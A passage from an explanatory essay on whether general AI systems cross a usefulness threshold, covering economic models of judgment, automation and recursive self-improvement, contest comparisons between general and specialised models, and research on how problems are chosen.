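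This curve is steep but smooth. *V* is 49 times *M* when γ is 0.98 and about 66 times *M* when γ is 0.985, and it does not jump at any value of γ below 1. It rises without limit as γ approaches 1 only because the basic model values distant gains as much as immediate ones. In their general model, Agrawal and colleagues multiply the gains of each later round by a further discount factor δ (delta). If γ is the same in every round, *V* becomes γ*M*/(1 − δγ). With δ at 0.95, even a worker who always finds another improvement gets only 20 times *M*. Agrawal and colleagues also expect opportunities to become harder to find as the work goes on, which flattens the curve further.

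A better tool raises *M*, and the formula multiplies the benefit. If design software adds the same amount to *M* for two designers, it is worth 11 times as much to the one with a γ of 0.99 as to the one with a γ of 0.9. Better tools therefore make opportunity judgment more valuable, but they tend to make implementation skill less valuable because software can do the calculations and drawings that used to require it.

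Payoff judgment enters the model through *M* = *p*α∆ − *c*, where *p* is the chance that the implementation succeeds, ∆ (capital delta this time) is what a success can be worth, and *c* is the cost of the effort. Payoff judgment is α (alpha), the chance that the worker can recognise the value of a success and make use of it. The paper's example is a physician with an AI system for diagnosis. If the physician rarely knows how to treat the condition, α is low and a more accurate diagnosis does little good. But a good tool also leads people to put in less effort of their own, so *p* might not rise at all. In that case, better payoff judgment would not make the tool more valuable.

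Few studies have measured these skills separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite one exception, an experiment in which Roldán-Monés gave randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition access to ChatGPT. It made weaker debaters' arguments clearer and improved stronger debaters' credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation and the other qualities reflect judgment. This reading fits their model, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two skills, and someone else might classify rhetoric differently.

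In the basic model, γ belongs to the person who uses the tool. The usefulness argument depends on a machine having its own γ, which would have to be higher than a person's to produce the largest gains. Applying the formula to such a machine extends the model. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb consider machines that spot opportunities, but they assume that a machine does this no better than a person.

### Better tools as a reason to keep the person

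With that assumption, they conclude that improving the tools may make full automation less likely, which runs against the usefulness argument. They reason that developers must set an automated system's judgment in advance, through rules or training data, while a person can adapt to the case at hand. So if a person spots an opportunity with probability γ, the machine does so with probability ργ, where ρ (rho) is at most 1.

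A small shortfall in γ can more than halve the value of the process. If a person's γ is 0.9, a machine 90 percent as good has a γ of 0.81. Without discounting, the person's process is worth 9 times *M* and the machine's only 4.3 times *M*, because the machine runs out of ideas sooner. To match the person, the machine must gain more than twice as much from each improvement, for instance by working more cheaply. If the person's γ is 0.99, a machine 90 percent as good must gain 12 times as much.

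A better tool lets a person achieve more, which raises the standard an automated system has to beat. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox and think it helps explain why full automation has often been slow. AT&T, for example, took nearly a century to fully automate telephone call switching. Automation succeeded earlier in work such as detecting financial fraud, where the necessary judgment was limited and stable.

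The paradox depends on the tool improving while the automated system does not. That may be reasonable for design software, but a better language model could improve both the assistant a designer uses and the agent that might replace the designer. Automation would then become more attractive if the agent improved faster than the designer's results did. The assumption that a machine's judgment is fixed in advance also excludes the general system of the usefulness argument, which is supposed to adapt to problems nobody prepared it for. The result is a good explanation of why narrow automation leaves people in place, but it doesn't show whether general systems would.

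### Tasks whose qualities multiply

A gradual improvement in machines can lead a firm to change its methods all at once. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply. If a product depends on three tasks and each reaches 90 percent of perfect quality, the product reaches only 73 percent. If one task fails completely, the other two are worth nothing. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

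Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none of them, even if the machines improve smoothly. A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. A product is worth $100 multiplied by the qualities of two tasks. A worker does each at a quality of 0.5, so the product is worth $25. A machine costs $25 for each task, and its quality *q* slowly rises towards 1. Leaving wages aside:

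- With the machine on one task, the firm keeps 50*q* − 25 dollars, which can never be more than $25.
- With the machine on both tasks, it keeps 100*q*² − 50 dollars, which passes $25 when *q* reaches about 0.87.

At that point the firm goes from no machines to two, and the value of its product jumps from $25 to $75. The machines cost $50, so profit is unchanged at first and rises only as *q* improves further. The change therefore appears as a threshold in output but only as a bend in the profit curve.

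In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken over. Someone with 30 hours for three tasks can spend 10 on each, and if a machine takes over one, they can spend 15 on each of the other two. The remaining human work may therefore improve, and it also matters more because its quality multiplies everything the machines do, so partial automation can raise workers' earnings. By this reasoning, a scientist who still chooses the problems for a very capable system would become more valuable until the system could choose them too.

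The order of the tasks matters as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain". In the model, a firm may do best to give AI a step that people perform better, if the step falls inside such a chain. This may be because a person who takes over halfway has to understand what the machine has done and then prepare the work for it to continue, and that effort may outweigh the benefit of the person's better work.

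In the chain model, the benefit of improving AI can also rise at some stages and fall at others, so usefulness need not rise steadily with ability. Demirer and colleagues report that existing patterns of automation fit the model, since AI is more likely to perform a step if it also performs the neighbouring ones. This evidence covers which steps firms give to AI, but does not establish how much more they produce as a result. It does suggest how people could lose the job of choosing problems or judging solutions before machines are better at it.

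### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to entire economies. In the summary of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that computers can invert matrices (a standard calculation with tables of numbers) very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls these remaining tasks weak links and argues that economic growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of them.

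Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model of growth. Its central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ below 1, so that tasks are poor substitutes. If σ is 0.5 and the economy produces amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and *Y*₃ of three equally important tasks, total output is

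*Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + 1/*Y*₃).

With 3 units of each of the three tasks, output is 1. Unlimited amounts of the first two tasks would raise output only to 3, the amount of the third. This version of the model is a form of Amdahl's law, with scarce tasks in place of slow ones.

Jones and Tonetti also show why automating a task need not bring an immediate gain. In their model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same for the task, so the firm gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If a person's productivity at a task stayed constant while a machine's grew by 3 percent a year, the machine would be twice as productive as the person about 23 years after taking over.

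Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had still benefited from better machines for the tasks already automated, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity. This is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The figure depends on which tasks firms automated and when, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They describe this measurement as "heroic" and the numbers as preliminary.

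They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy could have infinite income, so this date is best read as the point where the model breaks down. In the second case growth speeds up for decades beforehand, but the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. That takeover is the closest these models come to the threshold in the usefulness argument, but it requires automating every essential task in producing both goods and ideas. A system that could choose problems, judge solutions and carry out any work done at a computer would still leave physical tasks as weak links.

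Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously people take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, accepts the framework but argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. It therefore forecasts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. The past rate of automation can't easily settle this dispute, because it reflects machines that people had to design for each task, and the dispute is about whether general systems would end that requirement.

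### AI research that speeds up AI research

An economy-wide explosion would need machines to do almost everything, but a feedback loop inside AI research would need much less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such a loop could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their main loop has three links:

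1. More capable AI systems add to the research effort.
2. More research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, so that developers need less computation to train a system of a given ability.
3. Greater efficiency lets developers train more capable systems with the same computers.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and the effect grows from round to round only if that product is above 1.

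The paper puts the second link, from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. It measures the third link with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, and estimates that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. To close the loop, each additional point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15 percent. That would improve efficiency by about 15 percent, enough to add roughly one more point.

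There is hardly any direct evidence for the first link. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

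Multiplying the three links gives a factor of about 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. An initial improvement would grow to about 2.3 times its original size and then stop.

The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate, by Anson Ho, that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when one counts the whole process of building a model. If everything else stayed the same, each point would have to add only about 7 percent to research effort, less than the estimated 9. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the required figure. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they expect the first link to strengthen as models improve. In a note on the work, published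 by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop even if it did pass 1 for a time. AI systems might help with most of a research project but lack "taste", the researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and progress would then depend on the people who had it. Experiments also need computing power, however good the ideas are. Some improvements have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but take only the low-hanging fruit. If the easy improvements run out before the agents can make the harder ones, growth will spurt and then slow.

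The loop also needs only the ability to improve algorithms, not a general system, and developers can often measure that ability quickly and automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that the rest of the economy could use. AI could make rapid progress in software and mathematics but still be of limited help in running a hospital.

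*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason not to equate the loop with general AI. Its model compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and the shift to self-amplifying growth need not happen at any particular level of capability. More productive researchers can speed up progress without bringing that shift any closer. Even an agreed date for the arrival of general AI would therefore not establish when an intelligence explosion would start.

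### The slow work of adoption

Most of these models cover only briefly the period between building a capable machine and getting useful work from it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think this period is the main reason to expect no threshold. In May 2025 they argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability would immediately transform the economy.

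Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread after the main technical advances. Companies had to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments had to adapt the law. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, though it continued for decades. They expect AI to spread in a similar way. They argue that a model's abilities may be general, but people have to make it useful separately in each field. In 2025 they noted that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although the task seems trivial to a person.

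Narayanan and Kapoor also object to defining AGI by the share of valuable work that a system can do. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do. No laboratory test of the system could settle that. They distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it, both here and when discussing catastrophic risk.

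The best reply is that adapting a system to a new field is itself a problem that a general system could partly solve. It could study a firm's records, write the software that connects it to existing databases, draft new procedures, train the staff and test its own results on past cases. Electric motors could do none of this, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that agents could be "drop-in replacements" for workers, with no need for careful evaluation or integration. But the reply requires only that each new field need less human help than the last.

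Amdahl's law applies to adoption too. Suppose an industry would take ten years to adopt a new system, with six years spent building products, connecting software and training staff, and four spent changing regulations, renegotiating contracts and establishing trust. If the system did the six years of work 100 times as fast, adoption would still take just over four years. That is about two and a half times as fast as before, and much faster than the adoption of electricity. Going faster would require people to give their permission sooner, which they might do for a more capable system, but their consent would still be needed.

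Delay can also create the kind of jump that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. In their model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine is as cheap as a person. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every decision can't do this, and the machine may be far better than the doctor by the time the rule changes. The accumulated benefit would then arrive all at once. Regulators, insurers and managers would determine the date, so test scores alone would not predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful automation to arrive at very different times in different sectors, so many such jumps could happen without a sudden change in the economy as a whole.

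## General models against specialised programs on the same task

A general system can replace a narrow program only if it does that program's job well enough. Programming and mathematics contests allow the closest comparisons, because both kinds have attempted the same problems under published rules. In these comparisons, the work people did beforehand matters as much as the scores.

### A hand-made strategy against a newer model

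In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve puzzles, and automatic tests check whether each program is correct and fast enough. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's language models at this task. The first, o1, was a general model. OpenAI built the second, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) by training o1 further on programming problems and adding a strategy that engineers designed for the contest. The third, o3, was a newer general model without that strategy.

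The strategy worked as follows:

1. Engineers split each problem into the subtasks that the IOI scores separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote code to produce 256 test inputs, and the system grouped together candidates that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system ranked the groups using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests. Engineers had tuned the weights on problems from earlier years.
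4. The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest.

At the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its candidate programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so its selection strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems. For each whole problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

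OpenAI also simulated contests from CodeForces, a competition website that gives each contestant a rating.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The specialised system beat o1, the general model it came from, by 541 points, and o3, the next general model, beat the specialised system by 510. But o3 also had much more training than o1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of o3's lead came from being general and how much from being a newer and better model. Nor does it show whether the specialised system's strategy would have improved o3. It is clearer that o3 needed less human effort. Nobody had to split up the problems or tune a ranking formula, although people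 still chose the rule for picking 50 programs.

Hand-made strategies remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, in much the same procedure of generating, grouping and ranking solutions and submitting them in turn. The combination reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems. A specialised procedure can make up for some of a general model's weakness.

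### Three years of the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in 2024 and a general model in 2025.

According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the 2024 problems by hand into formal language, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof, working in a language called Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. The other solutions took up to three days, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold.

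The preparation involved more than translation. AlphaProof had trained for weeks before the contest by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems, and it kept training during the contest, on variations of the contest problems. AlphaGeometry 2 could attempt only problems that its purpose-built language could express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* describes extensions that let the language express 88 percent of the IMO geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, up from 66 percent. The program could not attempt the remaining 12 percent unless people extended the language further.

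In 2025 an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini, running in a mode called Deep Think, both read the official International Mathematical Olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that both models had failed on the sixth problem.

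Gemini's developers also helped it by giving it extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems, and general hints on approaching IMO questions. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, found that the general models it evaluated, which lacked this help, scored below 40 percent on the same IMO, against 83 percent for Deep Think. The research group Epoch AI, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, attributes Deep Think's result to potential that earlier models already had. Still, the developers had prepared Gemini once for the whole contest, whereas a year earlier experts had to prepare every problem.

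Several perfect scores followed in 2026, though the evidence for them varied in quality. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports announcements by two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, and a separate claim by Deedy Das, an investor who tested four other models himself. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) adds that the IMO's organisers marked the two companies' entries, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers from Das's four models.

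| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Marks from two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Marks from IMO coordinators, who did not examine how the system worked |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | 35 | OpenAI's own announcement |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | The companies' announcements; official marking according to Jurnalul |
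| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | An investor's claim, with marking by Claude-based agents |

Das's test comes closest to a direct contest in 2026, because Axiom Math specialises in mathematics and the other three companies make general models. But the systems tied at full marks, so the test cannot rank them. Another limitation is that Claude's maker was one of the companies tested. The exam has become too easy to separate the best machines, though it still separates people well, since only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks that year.

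### What a specialised prover still offers

Axiom Math's AxiomProver writes proofs in Lean. The company reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam exam, an American contest for undergraduates, eight of them within the exam time. General models have since solved all twelve too, by breaking the problems into smaller parts and revising their proofs whenever the Lean checker found an error.

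A formal proof spares people from checking each step, and general models can now write one too. Specialised provers, however, tend to depend on the form of their training material. *LAMP* (2026) describes them as learning mainly from competition problems and a fixed version of Mathlib, Lean's library of established results. They can fail when somebody renames a result in the library, and it is unclear how well they work in unfamiliar areas of mathematics.

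Specialised systems have also come to need less preparation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language and the system translates it into Lean itself. Two years earlier, experts had to do this translation for AlphaProof. Specialised systems can therefore work with little or no preparation per problem, as long as the problems all belong to one field. Five journals have accepted articles, written by people, that contain Axiom's proofs.

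### Proteins, chess and weather

Specialised systems still clearly lead in some fields outside these contests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaFold as its main example. AlphaFold's designers made it more accurate by fitting both its training and its network structure to proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues think a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry would need a specialised part for proteins to match AlphaFold. This prediction is plausible, but they cite no trial in which a general model attempted AlphaFold's task. AlphaFold probably leads partly because it learned from measured structures, while a language model learns mostly from what people have written.

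Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever, has general intelligence and decades of practice, but he has no chance against a good chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that such a program is no longer hard to write. Language models that choose their moves unaided have also played far below the best chess programs, which search through millions of positions.

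GraphCast, a weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and can produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90 percent of the measures in its developers' test. But both systems were specialised, so the result does not show whether a general model could forecast the weather.

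In all three fields, a program receives data in a fixed format and people can score its output with a number. These are close to the conditions under which Hassabis thought a problem suits AI. They let engineers put all their effort into improving one score, and general models are least useful where engineers have already done this.

### General systems that build or operate specialised ones

A general system can also write a specialised program when it needs one. When the solution to a programming puzzle was hard to check, o3 often wrote two programs, a fast one to submit and a slow one that tried every possibility and was useful only for that puzzle. It ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. If they differed, at least one program was wrong, and the slow one was simple enough to trust. Engineers had designed such checks for o1-ioi, whereas o3 developed this one through training.

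Operating an existing program may be easier still. A language model with access to a computer can run Stockfish, a free chess program, and pass on its moves, so that the pair plays as well as Stockfish alone. Whether this counts as a win for the general system depends on whether the rules allow the engine, but someone who only wants a good move has no reason to care. The same applies to a biologist who asks a language model for a protein structure and gets one that AlphaFold predicted.

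A general system can be useful without beating every specialised program if it can recognise which one suits a problem, put the problem into the right form and interpret the result. People used to do these jobs. Drexler's collection of services would divide the work similarly.

A general system can use a specialised program only if a suitable one exists or the system can make it. A model can write a slow checking program in moments, but creating AlphaFold required laboratory measurements as well as code. General systems may therefore be least able to replace specialists in fields where data are scarce.

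Specialised programs can also depend on general models. AlphaProof, the specialised entry of 2024, trained partly on about a million problems that its developers had translated into formal language using an adapted version of Gemini.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialisation wins for a mathematical reason as well. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns a search among a finite number of options, each with a value that the searcher learns only by examining it. Let *f* be one possible assignment of values to the options, *a*₁ and *a*₂ any two search methods that never examine an option twice, *m* the number of options examined, and *d* the list of values found. Then

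Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. Averaged over all possible problems, every method does equally well.

Suppose three boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. Whichever two they choose, they find at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help.

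Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents, so only four arrangements remain. Opening boxes 1 and 2 finds a prize in two of the four arrangements, while opening boxes 1 and 3 finds a prize in three. The second method is now better because the problems have something in common.

The theorem gives equal weight to every possible assignment of values, and in most of these, knowing the value of one option does not help predict the value of the next. The problems people care about are rarely like that. Nearby places have similar weather, and the same grammar and arithmetic appear in law, medicine and engineering. A method that uses these regularities can outperform others on a very large range of real problems without contradicting the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that good performance requires assumptions about the problem, but the theorem does not establish how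 narrow those assumptions have to be.

They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. This assumes that each task needs its own share. But when tasks have a common structure, training on one can improve another. Training on several can also make a model worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. Researchers have to find out by experiment which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between mathematics and protein folding.

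Their position is nearer to the usefulness argument than their paper's title suggests. They would replace AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to exceed people at any human task and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such a system would be general in the sense that matters to the usefulness argument. Hassabis objected that an earlier statement of their view confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They reply that human brains, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Even if that is true, a system that handled that same share could still take over the jobs people do.

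### Other reasons to choose a narrow program

A specialised program may be the better choice even if a general model gets the same score. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) mainly emphasise security. General models need huge and varied training data, which makes harmful or private material harder to find. A specialised program can also work with fewer permissions. For example, a program that only classifies images needs no access to the internet or a user's files, so an attacker who takes control of it can do less damage.

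They also draw on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. A less capable agent can still help a more capable one by doing the tasks where its disadvantage is smallest, which frees the better agent for other work. By this reasoning, narrow programs could remain useful alongside a general system that surpassed them at everything, if the general system were expensive enough to run.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge a statistical argument for general models, known as Stein's paradox. Someone who estimates three or more unrelated averages from noisy data can reduce the expected total error by using all the data together instead of estimating each average separately. The researchers answer that this ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The guarantee also covers only the total error. An individual estimate can get worse, so a specialised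 program might still do better on the one task it was made for.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) compare specialised programs with general models in police work. Developers of a face-matching program have to define a correct match, collect labelled examples and count errors, so they can compare error rates between ethnic groups before any officer uses it. A police force can put a general model to a new use by writing a prompt, without having to do any of this. This saving in preparation makes general systems attractive, but Relins and Birks regard it as the loss of a safeguard.

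Relins and Birks add that a person can check a narrow program by using information it lacks, such as knowledge of the case. Checking a general model's summary of a long file may require rereading the whole file, which removes most of the benefit. They therefore recommend a narrow tool wherever the data and expertise to build one are available. They also count any system that uses a general model at one of its steps as general, so assurances about a well-tested narrow program would not extend to a language model that operates it. They support their position with argument rather than an experiment, and they grant that narrow programs in criminal justice have a record of serious failures. Their argument still gives a reason why equal test scores might not lead to equal use.

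### Who sets the problems

One contest shows how well a system does at one task. To measure generality, researchers would have to give the same unmodified system many unrelated tasks and record the help it needed with each. OpenAI's comparison is a small step in this direction because it covers repairing faults in real software as well as solving programming puzzles. o3 won at the puzzles and also did much better than o1 at the repairs, without a strategy made for that test. The strategy of splitting IOI problems into subtasks would not have helped with the repairs. OpenAI has since found flaws in many of the repair test's checks.

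Even a perfect record across many contests would not show whether a system can choose problems worth solving, because people choose the contest problems beforehand. Olympiad organisers look for questions with a known answer that a talented student can solve in a few hours and examiners can mark consistently. Joseph Myers, who helped mark AlphaProof's solutions in 2024, also chaired the committee that selected that year's problems.

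## Experiments on choosing what to work on

Contest organisers pick problems they know how to mark, whereas a laboratory or firm has to choose among problems that differ in importance, difficulty and cost. According to the usefulness argument, a general system could make this choice too. Researchers have studied such choices in art students, a 1970s computer program that did mathematics, and language models.

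### A score for choosing problems

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the choice involves. Suppose a research group ranks its possible projects by the formula

score = value × chance of success ÷ cost.

It scores each of three candidates twice, once for its current methods and once for a general system that solves problems better and with fewer resources.

| Problem | Value | Chance and cost now | Score now | Chance and cost with a general system | Score with a general system |
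|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 and 5 | 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 0.8 and 4 | 4 | 0.95 and 1 | 19 |
| C | 5 | 0.95 and 1 | 4.75 | 0.99 and 0.5 | 9.9 |

The group should currently start with C, which is easy and not very important. With the general system, it should start with A, and the whole order reverses. The system changes which problems deserve attention because it solves them more reliably and with fewer resources. It needs no skill at choosing problems, and people can still do the ranking.

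The choice of project can also matter less when solving problems takes fewer resources. With a budget of 5, the group can now do either A, with an expected value of 10, or B and C together, with an expected value of 20.75. With the general system, the group can do all three using only 2.5 of its budget. But that works only for a short list, and somebody has to think of the problems on it, which takes what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call opportunity judgment.

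The group also has to estimate the chance of success before doing the work. If it believes the system has a 0.5 chance of solving A but the true chance is 0.1, A's real score is 10, and the group should have started with B.

Someone also has to choose the values. If somebody else valued C at 50 instead of 5, its score with the general system would be 99, and C would rank first. Patients, hospital managers and insurers might well disagree about this value. A more capable system could give them more information about the consequences of each project, but that would not settle whose values the formula should use.

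### Goals, questions and methods

"Choosing a problem" can refer to three levels of choice. Roitblat discusses climate change, which offers an example of each:

- Choosing a goal means deciding what to achieve, such as limiting the harm from climate change.
- Choosing a question means deciding what to work on in pursuit of the goal. People could try to emit less carbon, remove carbon from the air, or protect places that are at risk.
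- Choosing a method means deciding how to do it. To protect Venice, engineers could raise the city or put flood barriers at the entrance to its lagoon.

Whether a choice counts as a goal, a question or a method depends on who is choosing. Predicting protein structures was a question for Hassabis, whose goal was to advance science, but it was the goal of the engineers who built AlphaFold. Still, for any experiment, it helps to ask which choices people had already made. People often set the goal and the question and leave only the method to be chosen, as the mathematician Paul Erdős did with the many open problems that AI systems have since attempted.

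### Art students who looked for a problem

In 1964 the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels began watching art students choose what to draw. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, each of 31 students had an hour to draw a still life, choosing from the same 27 objects, which included a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. About half quickly arranged some objects, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, erased and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels called this second approach "problem finding". All the students had the same goal, but each had to decide which visual problem to solve.

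Art critics judged the problem finders' drawings more original and more attractive. The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found that the problem finders had been far more successful as artists. Eight of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding had given up art. Accounts of the study differ on details. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that five professors rated the drawings and that the follow-up included all 31 students, while edCircuit describes follow-ups seven years after the experiment and again eleven years later.

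The study suggests that people differ in how they look for problems, and that this difference is related to the quality of their work. It is weaker evidence that problem finding causes success, because the sample was small and students weren't randomly assigned to a way of working. A student who cared more about art might have explored for longer in the studio and also been more likely to stay in the profession. HKU reports that Moore's 1985 study of middle-school writers found the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't establish that problem finding causes success.

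Csikszentmihalyi thought that formulating a problem took far more than reason and drew on a person's whole experience. Twelve years after the first drawings, a computer program was following rules to do a version of problem formulation.

### A narrow program that chose its own problems

Douglas Lenat wrote the program, called AM, at Stanford. It developed new concepts in elementary mathematics under the guidance of heuristics, or rules of thumb. In the summary of his doctoral work, Lenat (1976), in *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*, explained that the heuristics communicated through an agenda, a list of tasks that the program might do next. AM worked in a cycle:

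1. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and gave reasons why each task might be worthwhile.
2. AM ranked the tasks by the strength of these reasons and took the one at the top.
3. While it worked on the task, AM could define new concepts and notice patterns among them.
4. Other heuristics rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness". Highly rated concepts gave AM reasons for further tasks, which then went onto the agenda.

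AM started with simple ideas about sets and arrived at the natural numbers and multiplication. It came to prime numbers by looking at numbers with unusually few divisors. Nobody had given it these topics to investigate.

AM could do nothing outside mathematics, so it is a counterexample to the claim that only a general system can choose problems. It was close to the "problem-putting machine" that Good had mentioned in 1962. But Lenat had set the goal of finding interesting mathematics, and his heuristics defined what counted as interesting, so AM chose only the questions.

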